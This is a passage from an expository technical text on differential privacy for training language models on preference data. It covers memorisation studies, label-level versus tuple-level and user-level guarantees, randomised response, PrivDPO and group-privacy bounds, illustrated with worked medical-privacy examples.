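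To test for something closer to personal data, Pappu and colleagues replaced a file path in 1,489 of the programs with an invented one that looked private, such as a path to a folder with someone's full name.

| Use of the programs in training | Whole-program group memorised | Private-looking paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
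| Direct preference learning, 2-billion-parameter model | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Direct preference learning, 7-billion-parameter model | 19.5% | 0.6% |

The method in the last two rows is identity preference optimization, a close relative of DPO. The gap between 0.9% and almost 20% makes sense, because in reinforcement learning the language model receives only a reward model's scores, not the recorded text. The reinforcement learning runs used a different family of models, however, so the comparison is not exact. The two approaches also differ much less in the right-hand column, so the 20-fold gap does not hold for every kind of content.

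These percentages also measure only how often an observer who supplies the context gets back the completion, which is narrower than the leak of a patient's question. By analogy, someone would have to type in most of the engineer's prompt to retrieve the response. DPO would probably be similar, since no term in its loss directly rewards the model for producing the prompt. Pappu and colleagues found that the model had memorised fewer than 0.5% of the prompts from the reinforcement learning stage, even after 70 passes through the data. They also tested ordinary language, including HH-RLHF, and again found little memorisation of reward-model data.

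But models do sometimes reproduce prompts that their training never rewarded them for producing. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied models with published post-training data, so that they could check the models' output against it. One was Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with PPO to answer mathematics questions. The training rewarded its answers and never required it to write a question. Barbero and colleagues sampled 100,000 texts from the model and found training questions among them word for word. They also measured the probability the model gave each training question before and after reinforcement learning, and for some questions it rose from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. They couldn't explain the mechanism.

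Their larger experiment used OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They sampled a million texts from the 13-billion-parameter version and compared each one with the 939,000 examples from its supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates good answers. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and counted a pair as a match if the similarity was above 0.95. They estimate that comparing letters would have missed at least nine in ten of the matches. In one case, the generated text had the same arithmetic question and answer as a training example but different wrong options. The pair scored 0.986 on meaning but only 0.699 on letters, where the usual threshold for a match is 0.9.

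The extracted material was good enough to train on. On most benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 930,000 filtered samples came close to one trained on the original data, but it scored 50% on an instruction-following test, compared with 66% for the other model.

This is a serious leak for a company worried about rivals copying its data, but similarity of meaning is an uncertain measure of the privacy risk to the engineer with Parkinson's disease. A generated question about a 41-year-old teacher in Ohio with the same disease might score as a close match without revealing anything about the engineer, because the identifying details have changed. A loose paraphrase that kept the engineer's age, job, city and drug could score lower and still identify the engineer.

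The OLMo 2 experiment is also hard to apply to the engineer's case for other reasons. Barbero and colleagues left out the stage in which the model's developers trained it on 378,000 preference examples with DPO. Their method also requires control over the exact format of the model's input, which companies that keep their weights private don't normally allow. They found that a model was more likely to memorise an example if similar ones appeared earlier in training or if the data held several versions of it. One person's unusual medical history would rarely have such near-copies, which should make it less likely to resurface than a stock algebra problem. However, a low average risk doesn't rule out a high risk for a particular record, whereas differential privacy limits the risk for every record.

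The third premise also includes a weaker claim, that an observer could learn that a record was used without recovering any of its text. That is sometimes enough to do harm. If a clinic tunes a model only on questions from its Parkinson's patients, anyone who can show that the engineer's record was in the data learns that the engineer has Parkinson's.

Mireshghallah and Li think that researchers worry too much about leaks through a model's weights. They classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorisation of training data or with cryptographic protection of chats. In their view, the more pressing harms come from how companies collect and keep conversations, and from AI systems that infer or gather personal details. They list several incidents, including the exposure of more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, through public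 links. An outsider may well be more likely to get the engineer's chat from a server than from a model's weights, and private training doesn't protect servers. Their argument is about priorities, though, and doesn't reduce the risk of a leak through the weights. Unlike a public link, which a company can take down, an open model can't be recalled once thousands of people have downloaded it.

The evidence supports a modest form of the third premise. Models can reproduce post-training data, and models trained with one close relative of DPO have reproduced preference data at a substantial rate. Neither study extracted a real person's sensitive question from a model that had learned it through preference training.

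### Public text and private text

Jiang and colleagues don't think these premises justify protecting the text. They argue that prompts and responses in DPO datasets are typically not private, because language models generated them or they come from public sources. In TL;DR, their example, the post was already on Reddit and a model wrote the summaries, so outsiders don't know only which summary the annotator preferred. They recommend protecting the preference alone, because noise that hides the whole record damages the model to protect text that anyone can read.

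Their stronger reason is that the text is already public, which leaves little to protect, although a Reddit user who later deletes a post might still want it protected. Their weaker reason is that a model wrote the text. A model wrote both answers to the engineer, and the first still contains the diagnosis and the drug. A response can reveal the contents of its prompt, so whether it needs protection depends on whether the prompt was private.

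| Source of the tuples | Author of the prompt | Better argument |
|---|---|---|
| New judgements on TL;DR posts | Reddit user, in public | Jiang and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF as released | Paid crowdworker | Jiang and colleagues, as far as the text goes |
| Prompts that a model invented | Language model | Jiang and colleagues |
| Rated chats from a consumer product | End user, in private | Cho and Sun |
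| Chats that refer to connected medical records | End user, in private | Cho and Sun |

The released versions of TL;DR and HH-RLHF include the preferences as well as the text, so neither kind of private training protects anyone whose data is in those files. Both sides use them as stand-ins for data that they can't obtain. Jiang and colleagues' "typically" fairly describes the datasets that researchers share, but it is much less certain to describe what companies train on, since companies publish little about their preference data. Jiang and colleagues name healthcare, finance and legal assistance as areas where preference data is especially risky, and there the prompt is likely to be at least as sensitive as the choice between two answers.

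A developer with both kinds of data could protect only the preferences when the text comes from public posts, and the whole tuple when it comes from its users' chats. It could also exclude health chats, which requires no noise, but OpenAI's announcements show the difficulties with this. Most health conversations took place outside the space meant for them, and the promise not to train on conversations that used connected records lasted less than four months after the July launch.

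### From private text to the single tuple

The fourth step contains two claims, that the text needs protection and that the right unit is one tuple, and the premises support only the first. If a prompt can identify a patient and training can leak it, the text needs protection that a guarantee for the label alone doesn't provide. Cho and Sun write that the "relevant target is the end-user" and conclude that privacy should cover the full tuple rather than the label. That reasoning shows that the label is too small a unit, but if the target is the end user, the obvious unit is everything that user contributed.

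Tuple-level and person-level privacy are the same only when each person supplies one tuple. A patient deciding whether to change drugs may come back every week for two months and rate an answer each time. One rated conversation can also produce several tuples, and the diagnosis in the first message would usually appear in all of them. The patient then has weaker protection than any one tuple.

The case for protecting tuples rather than people is mostly practical. To protect all of a person's records together, the developer has to know which records belong to that person, and companies' current privacy precautions can remove that information. Anthropic removes the user's ID from rated conversations and does not combine them with the user's other chats. This keeps its staff from assembling a file on a user, but it also leaves anyone training on the ratings with no simple way to tell that eight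 of them came from the same patient.

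## Protecting only the preference label

Much of the research on private preference training protects only the label y, rather than the whole tuple. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) defines this protection for datasets D and D′ that hold the same prompts and responses and differ in one label. A procedure has label-level (ε, δ) privacy if it satisfies the usual inequality for every such pair of datasets. These are far fewer pairs than tuple-level privacy covers. The bus driver's record, for example, has only one alternative, which keeps the same question and answers but marks a2 as better instead of a1.

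Chowdhury and colleagues chose this unit because they consider the annotator the person at risk. They argue that the prompts typically come from a dataset that is already public, so only the annotator's choice is secret. Teku, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *PROPS*, make the same assumption and describe what a choice could reveal. Doctors reveal their clinical judgement when they rank diagnoses that a model produced from published case reports, and policymakers reveal their views on an issue when they rate a model's analysis of public survey questions. Jiang and colleagues add that choices on politically charged prompts could expose an annotator to harassment or discrimination at work.

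These are real risks, and in each case the text could well be public. But Teku and colleagues also count "anonymized symptoms" as suitable public prompts. This is a problem because a description without a name can still fit only one patient, as in the example of the engineer with Parkinson's disease.

### Randomised response

The simplest way to protect a yes-or-no answer is to flip it at random. Stanley Warner proposed this method, called randomised response, in 1965 for surveys with sensitive questions. Applied to a preference label, it keeps the true label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and records the opposite otherwise.

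At ε = 1, the rule keeps the label with probability 0.73 and flips it with probability 0.27. The record therefore shows a1 with probability 0.73 if the annotator preferred the cautious answer to the bus driver, and with probability 0.27 if the annotator preferred the breezy one. The ratio of these probabilities is e, the largest the definition allows with δ = 0. Someone who had no idea which answer the annotator preferred can be at most 73% sure after reading the record.

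The flip can happen on the annotator's device, so the developer never holds the true label. This is the local model of differential privacy, which works for labels but is awkward for prompts because an annotator has to read them. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, use the local model for both reward models and DPO. Everything the developer does with the flipped labels is post-processing, so it can train on them as often as it likes without further privacy loss.

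The flips distort what a reward model learns. In the earlier example, the two answers' scores differed by 1.2, so 77% of annotators would choose the cautious one. After randomised response at ε = 1, only 62% of the recorded labels favour it. A reward model trained on those labels without correcting for the flips learns a gap of 0.51, less than half the true one.

Because the developer knows the flip rate, it can correct for this. One correction is to fit the probability of the *recorded* label, which is 0.73 times the probability of that preference plus 0.27 times the probability of the opposite one. Another changes the loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, work out the version for DPO. Let q be the flip rate, L the DPO loss for the recorded label and L′ the loss for the opposite label. The corrected loss is

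[(1 − q)L − qL′] / (1 − 2q),

which at ε = 1 comes to 1.58L − 0.58L′. Averaged over the random flip, it equals the ordinary loss on the true label. Their paper is about careless and ambiguous labels rather than privacy, but the mathematics is the same, and with randomised response the developer doesn't have to guess the flip rate.

Theorists have disagreed about whether the changed loss is necessary. The 2023 paper on reward estimation introduced it because the paper's error bound for the first correction holds only when ε is above a certain threshold. Weng, He and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, later proved that the first correction is close to optimal at every ε. In their bound, flipping labels multiplies the squared error by ((e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1))², so a developer needs about that many times as many comparisons for the same accuracy guarantee.

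| ε | Chance that the recorded label is true | Comparisons needed, relative to no privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | about 400 times |
| 0.5 | 62% | about 17 times |
| 1 | 73% | about 4.7 times |
| 2 | 88% | about 1.7 times |

If annotators trust the developer with their true labels, privacy can add less error. In the 2023 analysis, this extra error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons, instead of 1/√n. With 100 times more data, it falls by a factor of 100 rather than 10.

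Correcting for the random flips also makes tampering more harmful. Zhou and colleagues show that a label someone alters after the flip does more damage than one altered before it. This is because the correction multiplies the influence of every recorded label, including forged ones, by 2.16 at ε = 1. If the flip happens on annotators' devices, a dishonest annotator can skip it and send any label they like.

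### How the two guarantees relate

Tuple-level privacy implies label-level privacy at the same ε and δ, because two datasets that differ in only one label differ in exactly one tuple. Here ε is defined for replacing a tuple, so a value computed for adding or removing one needs to be converted first.

Label-level privacy does not imply tuple-level privacy. A procedure that deletes the labels and publishes every prompt and both responses in full has perfect label-level privacy, with ε = 0 and δ = 0, because changing a label has no effect on its output. But replacing the bus driver's tuple with the one containing the question about sourdough changes the probability that the output mentions a school bus driver on lithium from 1 to 0. Tuple-level privacy would require 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, which is false for every ε unless δ = 1.

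Nobody would use that procedure to train a model, but a real training step comes close to it. Developers usually fine-tune a model on the preferred responses before they run DPO, and this gives the preferences away. Jiang and colleagues replace it with a step they call PrivSFT, which trains on both responses equally:

loss = −½ [log π(a1 | x) + log π(a2 | x)].

Swapping a1 and a2 leaves this training loss unchanged, so the label has no influence and the step adds no label-level privacy loss. The step also trains the model, without any noise, to produce both answers to the bus driver. When Pappu and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on computer programs, their model reproduced half of the private-looking file paths. This doesn't matter for public text, but for the bus driver's record, label-level accounting would assign zero privacy loss to the step most likely to leak it.

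### One direction or every direction

A label is cheaper to protect than a tuple because changing it has a much more limited effect on training. Jiang and colleagues show this for DPO. For a given prompt and pair of responses, let

v = ∇log π(a1 | x) − ∇log π(a2 | x).

This is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make a1 more likely relative to a2. It depends on the text and the current model but not on the label. Let ψ be the probability that the current model gives to a2 being the preferred answer. Differentiating the DPO loss gives

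- −βψv if the annotator chose a1
- +β(1 − ψ)v if the annotator chose a2.

Subtracting the second gradient from the first leaves −βv. The ψ terms cancel, so flipping the label always shifts the gradient by the same amount along the same line. At the start of training ψ is 0.5, so with β at 0.1 the two possible gradients are −0.05v and +0.05v. An observer who knows the text already knows v and only has to tell which of the two gradients was used, so noise along that line is enough to hide the label.

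Replacing the whole tuple changes v. The question about sourdough has its own v, which may point anywhere in a space with billions of dimensions. The developer can't know in advance which direction would expose the bus driver, so it has to add noise in all of them. In Jiang and colleagues' analysis, the resulting error grows with the square root of the number of parameters. When noise is added only along v, the error depends instead on how long the v vectors are and how closely those of different tuples align.

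The evidence that this second quantity is small in practice is weak. Jiang and colleagues computed 32 gradients from a 3-billion-parameter model and found that 20 directions accounted for 89% of their variation. But 32 gradients can span at most 32 directions, so 20 of those would account for 63% even if the variation were spread evenly. Their bounds also show that the error from whole-gradient noise falls faster as batches grow, which narrows the gap for developers who can use very large batches.

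The same algebra implies that the gradients for the two labels point in exactly opposite directions. If both are longer than DP-SGD's clipping length C, flipping the label moves the clipped sum by 2C, which is the most that replacing the entire tuple could move it. In the worst case, DP-SGD therefore protects the label no better than it protects the entire tuple, despite the extra noise.

### PrivDPO

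Jiang and colleagues turn the one-direction result into a training method, PrivDPO. For a tuple whose annotator chose a1, it replaces the number ψ in the gradient with

- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1)
- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), otherwise.

At ε = 1 and ψ = 0.5, the replacement is 1.08 with probability 0.73 and −1.08 with probability 0.27. The average is 0.5, so the expected step is the same as in ordinary DPO. If the annotator had chosen a2, the same two gradients would be possible with their probabilities swapped. The ratio of the two probabilities is e, which gives label-level privacy at ε = 1.

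In a single step, the replacement has a standard deviation of 0.96, nearly twice the value it replaces, so training relies on averaging over batches to reduce the noise. The method is easy to run, however, because multiplying a tuple's loss by a random number has the same effect as changing ψ. The developer never has to handle the tuples' gradients separately, each of which would take up over 100 gigabytes for a model with more than 30 billion parameters.

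PrivDPO is mathematically the same as randomised response followed by the corrected loss from *Provably Robust DPO*. The gradient of that loss, 1.58L − 0.58L′, is −β(ψ + 0.58)v when randomised response keeps the label and −β(ψ − 1.58)v when it reverses the label. PrivDPO produces the same two gradients with the same probabilities. Jiang and colleagues write that simple post-processing of flipped labels can't remove the bias, but changing the loss does.

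PrivDPO draws new random numbers each time it uses a tuple, so a second pass through the data at ε = 1 raises the total to ε = 2. Jiang and colleagues train for only one pass. Because of the equivalence, a developer can instead apply the random flip to each label once and then train with the corrected loss. The total stays at ε = 1 for any number of passes and any number of models, and the developer never needs to see the true labels.

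Jiang and colleagues tested PrivDPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open 3-billion-parameter model. Reward accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which training favoured the response the human preferred, so random guessing would score 50%. Reward margin measures how strongly training favoured that response.

| Method | Label-level ε | Reward accuracy | Reward margin |
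|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response, uncorrected | 0.5 | 58.6% | 0.040 |
| PrivDPO | 0.5 | 59.4% | 0.154 |
| Randomised response, uncorrected | 1 | 60.3% | 0.109 |
| PrivDPO | 1 | 63.6% | 0.316 |
| Ordinary DPO | no privacy | 64.8% | 0.393 |

At ε = 1, privacy lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with PrivDPO and by 4.5 points with uncorrected randomised response. These are mostly single runs, and accuracy varied by about one point between random seeds, so the 1.2-point drop is barely distinguishable from zero. PrivDPO's drop was 1.3 points for a Llama model of similar size and 2.7 points for the older Pythia-2.8B, where it beat randomised response by only one point.

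Given the equivalence, the table measures the benefit of correcting for the flips. It doesn't show that adding noise to the gradient is better than adding it to the label. Without the correction, the average push towards the preferred answer is proportional to ψ − 0.27 instead of ψ, so it reaches zero when the model is 73% confident in that answer. This helps explain the small margins.

Jiang and colleagues also tried to recover the labels from the trained models, using an attacker who knows the text and guesses which response the annotator preferred. They counted only the attacker's extra success on training data, beyond what general patterns in human preferences would allow. That advantage was 9.8 percentage points for ordinary DPO and 0.6 for PrivDPO at ε = 1. Subtracting general knowledge is fair because differential privacy doesn't hide what a model could learn from everyone else. If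 most people prefer the cautious answer, an outsider can guess that this annotator did too.

### Letting the model repair the labels

PROPS, the method of Teku and colleagues, also starts from randomised response but tries to replace the wrong labels. It flips labels at random across the whole dataset, splits the data in half and runs DPO on the first half. The resulting model then predicts which response is preferred in each pair in the second half. PROPS combines this prediction with the randomised human label to find the most likely true label, and trains on the result. The steps after randomisation cause no further privacy loss, because the model has been trained only on randomised labels and the text is treated as public.

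With only two sources, the most likely label is the one from the source that is wrong less often. At ε = 0.1, flipped labels are wrong 47.5% of the time, so labels from a model that is right 53% of the time replace all of them. At ε = 1, flipped labels are wrong 27% of the time, and the model's labels are used only if it is more than 73% accurate. None of the three models in Jiang and colleagues' main experiment reached 67% on HH-RLHF, even without privacy. On data that hard, PROPS at ε = 1 would probably use only the flipped labels.

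PROPS should therefore help most when ε is very small, but experiments only partly support this. Teku and colleagues compared it with randomised response on three models of up to a billion parameters, using GPT-4 as the judge. On a dataset about truthfulness, PROPS won or tied 62% to 72% of comparisons at ε = 0.1 and 46% to 63% at ε = 1. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it did better at the larger ε, winning or tying 47% to 55% at ε = 0.1 and 59% to 84% at ε = 1. Counting ties as successes also inflates these figures, because two equally good models would score above 50%.

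Jiang and colleagues raise the more basic objection that PROPS breaks the label-level guarantee, because it uses part of the training data for ordinary fine-tuning without privacy.

### The same ε for different promises

An ε of 1 for the label and an ε of 1 for the tuple limit different things. Suppose an observer thinks two possibilities for the bus driver's record are equally likely. The table gives the highest confidence the observer can reach after seeing the released model, assuming δ = 0 and adjacency by replacement.

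| Question | Label-level ε = 1 | Tuple-level ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the annotator prefer a1 or a2? | 73% | 73% |
| Does the driver take lithium or an antidepressant? | No limit | 73% |
| Is the record about a bus driver or about sourdough? | No limit | 73% |

PrivDPO shows that the label-level figure is a poor measure of how well the text is protected. Jiang and colleagues assume that an observer can see the noisy gradients. If a batch held only the bus driver's tuple, its gradient would be an exact multiple of v. An observer who suspected that the record was there could compute v from the text and check whether the gradient was a multiple of it.

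Ranking methods by quality "at the same ε" is therefore misleading when they protect different units. Teku and colleagues do this when they compare PROPS with DP-SGD. They write that PROPS "simultaneously provides stronger privacy guarantees" because its δ is zero, but that can be true only of the label, since PROPS does not protect the prompt or responses. Jiang and colleagues are more careful and leave DP-SGD, which they ran at ε = 16, out of their main comparison.

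The PrivDPO paper acknowledges that "protecting only the preference signal is insufficient" if the prompts or responses contain sensitive or proprietary information. It presents PrivDPO as a complement to methods that protect the whole record.

Gao and Yang object to partial protection in general, whether it covers only the labels or only the prompts, because an adversary can still infer sensitive facts from whatever is left exposed. How much this matters depends on whether the text was already public. A developer who mistakenly treats private text as public leaves it with no privacy guarantee, which is more serious than treating public text as private and getting a worse model than necessary.

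### Protecting only the prompt

In *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) instead protect the prompt but not the label. They examined about 12,000 real prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and found at least a thousand pieces of sensitive text. The dataset's publishers had already tried to remove every conversation that contained personal information.

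Their main concern is that annotators read the prompts before training starts, a leak DP-SGD can't prevent, so they show annotators synthetic prompts instead. They fine-tune a language model on 180,000 real prompts with differential privacy and have it write a million new ones. They then sort the new prompts into 1,000 clusters by meaning, count how many real prompts fall nearest to each cluster, add noise to the counts, and keep a selection of the new prompts that matches the noisy counts. Because post-processing preserves differential privacy, anyone can read, answer or train on that selection without further privacy loss for the people who wrote the originals.

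The invented prompts worked almost as well as the real ones. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the invented prompts, with answers written by GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 preferred its responses to a fixed baseline's 67.8% of the time. The figure was 68.9% for a model trained on the real prompts, and 60.7% for one trained privately on the real prompts and answers at a similar ε. The privacy guarantee is weak, with ε at 5.98 for adding or removing one prompt. An observer who thinks there is a 10% chance that the bus driver's question was in the data could in principle become 98% sure.

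In another experiment, reinforcement learning on the invented prompts improved the model about as much as training on real ones. That experiment used a ready-made reward model trained on public preferences, so it involved no private labels. If a developer hired annotators to compare responses to the invented prompts, the annotators' choices would have no protection.

Randomised response could protect the annotator's choice, and combining it with the method that keeps end users' prompts out of the training data would protect both. But the combination couldn't use the preferences that people express in their own chats. When the bus driver picks one of two answers, that choice is about the driver's real question, which the method is meant to exclude.

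## One person or one fact across several tuples

If the engineer with Parkinson's disease compares two answers about the same change of medication every week for two months, the dataset holds eight tuples from one person. Tuple-level privacy limits what the model can reveal about each tuple, but the limit on what it can reveal about all eight together is much weaker.

User-level privacy protects all of a person's tuples together. Two datasets are adjacent if one contains everything a particular person contributed, the other contains none of it, and everyone else's data is the same. At a user-level ε of 1, the limit on how much an observer's beliefs can change is the same whether that person contributed one tuple or eight.

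Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, object to record-level guarantees because they protect people unequally. Someone who contributes one record gets the stated ε, while a frequent contributor gets weaker protection and is also more likely to have repeated something across records. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, give the example of a person's religion or politics, which may run through many of their emails, so a guarantee for each email does little to hide it.

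### The group privacy rule

A tuple-level guarantee implies a weaker one for any k tuples. The proof applies the definition once per tuple, just as the conversion from add/remove to replacement applied it twice. If D′ is the dataset without the engineer's k tuples, then

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ · (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

So ε becomes kε, and δ is multiplied by the sum of e^(jε) for j from 0 to k − 1. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives the rule in this form for a single fact that affects k records. Starting from ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the rule gives these values:

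| Tuples, k | ε | δ | Highest belief starting from 10%, ignoring δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.00001 | 23% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.00011 | 69% |
| 8 | 8 | 0.017 | 99.7% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.13 | over 99.9% |
| 12 | 12 | 0.95 | over 99.9% |
| 13 | 13 | over 1 | no limit |

When k is 13 or more, the rule's δ exceeds 1. No probability is greater than 1, so the inequality holds for every procedure, including one that publishes the engineer's chats in full.

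A smaller δ postpones this. At δ = 10⁻⁹, close to the value in Cho and Sun's theoretical analysis, ten tuples give a total δ of about 0.000013, and the total δ passes 1 only at k = 22. But ε for ten tuples is still 10, enough for an observer to become almost certain.

These figures are for adding or removing tuples. To hide which illness the engineer's eight tuples describe, the guarantee must cover replacing all eight, which takes eight removals and eight additions. With k = 16, the rule gives no limit at δ = 10⁻⁵.

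The general rule has to hold for every procedure with the tuple-level guarantee, and DP-SGD behaves much better than the worst of them. These bounds therefore don't show that anything leaks, and a δ of 0.13 for ten tuples doesn't mean that the engineer has a 13% chance of exposure. In the earlier example of a single training step on the full dataset with a noise multiplier of 1, ε is about 4.4 for one tuple at δ = 10⁻⁵. For three tuples, the general rule gives ε ≈ 13.1 at δ ≈ 0.064, while the exact formula for Gaussian noise gives ε ≈ 8.3 at the same δ.

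Random batches also help. Cho and Sun's batches each sample 0.2% of the tuples, so a batch contains at least one of the engineer's eight tuples about 1.6% of the time, and two or more only about once in 9,000 batches. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to calculate the exact guarantee for k records under DP-SGD. In its examples of 2,000 steps at a fixed δ, ε grew almost in proportion to k. With the best general method, ε grew exponentially, and at the two lower noise levels there was no finite ε once k was large enough. A developer that knows the largest number of tuples from one person should therefore use the exact calculation. An outsider who knows only the published ε and δ has to use the group rule.

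### Repetition without a frequent user

A fact can appear in many tuples even if the person typed it only once. Suppose an annotator ranks four responses to the engineer's question from best to worst. The ranking contains six pairs, so a developer that treats each pair as a tuple includes the same prompt six times. If each tuple is protected at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the group rule gives ε = 6 and δ ≈ 0.0023 for the prompt.

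Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, solve this issue for a related kind of training, in which a model generates eight answers to each problem and a program checks them. If the trainer clipped each answer's gradient to length C, one problem could move the sum by up to 8C. They instead combine the eight answers' gradients into one and clip that, so a problem can move the sum by at most C, however many answers the model generates. The limit of C holds only if no calculation before clipping mixes different problems, as rescaling rewards across the whole batch would.

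Their 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained at ε = 8, kept 85% to 90% of the improvement from non-private training on two mathematics benchmarks, but only 45% on a test of common-sense questions. The same change would work for the six preference pairs, because the trainer can add up their gradients before clipping. It would protect one prompt and everything derived from it, but it would share the limitation that Zhao and colleagues state for their own method, whose unit "is a prompt, not a person".

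Facts also repeat within a conversation, because each prompt usually includes the earlier turns. If the engineer gives the diagnosis in the first message and rates five replies, the rule gives ε = 5 and δ ≈ 0.0009 for the diagnosis. A developer can treat the whole conversation as one unit even after deleting user IDs, if it keeps a label for the conversation. *How to DP-fy Your Data* accepts units smaller than a person for some applications, especially if the developer also tests the result against realistic attacks. One of its examples is a single user's data from one month, but it generally advises protecting at least the whole user whenever possible.

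Conversation labels do not identify near-duplicates. Someone who gets a poor answer may paste the question into a new chat and change one sentence. A filter for exact copies would keep both versions, each with the age, city and drug. Developers can also create near-duplicates by paraphrasing real prompts to enlarge a small dataset, but they know which prompts belong together and can count each original and its paraphrases as one unit.

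### People who appear in other people's data

User-level privacy has a similar gap when several people write about the same person. Using separate accounts, the engineer's partner may ask how to help someone in their thirties with Parkinson's, and a sister may ask whether the disease is hereditary. *How to DP-fy Your Data* also describes several relatives discussing one family member's illness. The group rule then applies to the number of people instead of the number of tuples. At a user-level ε of 1, a fact in three people's data has a guarantee of ε = 3.

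Ganesh and colleagues propose a definition for records that concern several people. Their example is an email in which Alice hopes that Bob is recovering well from surgery. If the developer assigns each email only to its sender, Bob's surgery counts as Alice's data. Their definition instead links each record to a set of people. Two datasets are adjacent if they differ only in the text of records linked to one person. The guarantee then covers every email Bob sent or received, but it treats the links as fixed, so it doesn't formally hide how many emails involve him.

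Linking records to several people makes it much harder to limit how many each person contributes. The developer can pick any k records from each person if every record has one owner, but an email shared by Alice and Bob counts toward both their limits. In a small example from Ganesh and colleagues, four people share five emails and Bob is involved in four of them, so a limit of two per person leaves at most three emails. Finding the largest permitted selection is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large dataset. Ganesh and colleagues found that a simple greedy method, which gives priority to records linked to fewer people, performed about as well as more elaborate ones in most of their tests. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) describes a version that many machines can run together.

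Even when the prompt mentions nobody else, a preference tuple often involves two people, the end user who wrote the prompt and the annotator who compared the responses. Grouping tuples by end user protects the user's questions but leaves the annotator's choices spread over many privacy units. If the developer links each tuple to both people and sets a limit of ten tuples per person, the developer can train on at most ten of the 500 tuples that an annotator judged.

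The definition is hardest to apply to relatives. A prompt about "my husband" doesn't identify him the way an email identifies its recipients. To link the partner's question to the engineer, the developer would have to work out who the husband is, which is the kind of inference that private training is supposed to prevent. Ganesh and colleagues assume that the links are readily available. When links are hard to establish, as with faces in photographs, they suggest it may be better to go back to one owner per record.

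### Making the fact the unit

Pufferfish privacy, a generalisation of differential privacy, protects a fact directly instead of counting the records that contain it. The developer first lists pairs of alternative secrets. For example, s could be "the engineer has Parkinson's disease" and s′ "the engineer has essential tremor", a more common cause of shaking hands. The developer also specifies a family of probability models, each describing how either diagnosis would show up in the data. A procedure M satisfies the definition if, for every such pair, every model θ in the family and every set S of outputs,

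P[M(D) ∈ S | s, θ] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D) ∈ S | s′, θ],

and the same holds with s and s′ exchanged. In ordinary differential privacy, the datasets are fixed and only the procedure is random. Here the data is random too, because what the engineer types depends on the diagnosis.

Suppose a developer publishes the number of prompts that mention Parkinson's, after adding Laplace noise of scale b. Changing the true count by c then changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^(c/b). One tuple changes the count by at most one, so b = 1 is enough for tuple-level privacy at ε = 1. But if the diagnosis determines whether all eight of the engineer's prompts mention the disease, it changes the count by eight, and with b = 1 an observer's odds on the diagnosis could change by a factor of e^8, nearly 3,000. Pufferfish privacy at ε = 1 would require b = 8. If every model in the family implies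 that the engineer names the disease in at most two prompts, b = 2 is enough. A model can also include the partner's and sister's questions without anyone labeling which prompts are theirs.

The drawback is that the guarantee depends on those models. If the engineer names the disease in all eight prompts but every model allows for only two, the stated protection doesn't hold. Differential privacy doesn't depend on assumptions about what people write.

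It is also unclear how to train a language model this way. DP-SGD depends on adding up the privacy loss over thousands of steps, and the composition results that Lin and colleagues cite for Pufferfish privacy hold only under particular conditions on both the procedure and the model of the data. For now, the framework is more useful for specifying exactly which fact to protect than for training a model that protects it.

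### Limiting each person's influence

A developer with usable account IDs can provide user-level privacy by keeping at most k tuples from each person and running ordinary DP-SGD with enough noise to hide k tuples at once.

Alternatively, it can clip by person. At each step it samples people instead of tuples, averages the gradients of each sampled person's tuples, clips that average to length C and adds noise. Suppose the engineer's eight gradients all have length 1 and point the same way. Clipping them separately at C = 1 would let them move the sum by eight, but averaging them first limits the change to one.

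If the eight gradients point in unrelated directions, their average is only about 0.35 long. The developer can then choose a smaller C and so add less noise. This helps explain why Charles and colleagues found that clipping by person had the biggest advantage when each person's data was varied. Eight questions about one change of medication are not very varied, so the advantage would probably be small for people like the engineer.

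Chua and colleagues compared the two methods by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model with 125 million parameters, on 240,173 emails from employees of the energy company Enron. Each sender was one unit. The table gives perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

| User-level ε | Capping | Clipping by person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.3 | 35.1 |
| 1 | 33.5 | 33.4 |
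| 3 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| 8 | 28.5 | 28.3 |

The choice of method made little difference compared with the effect of making training private. Without noise, and with ten emails per sender, perplexity was 19.5 for capping and 18.6 for clipping by person. The comparison may also slightly disadvantage capping, because the experiment repeated emails from senders who had fewer than k. On book summaries, with each book as a unit, the methods were again within about 0.1 of each other.

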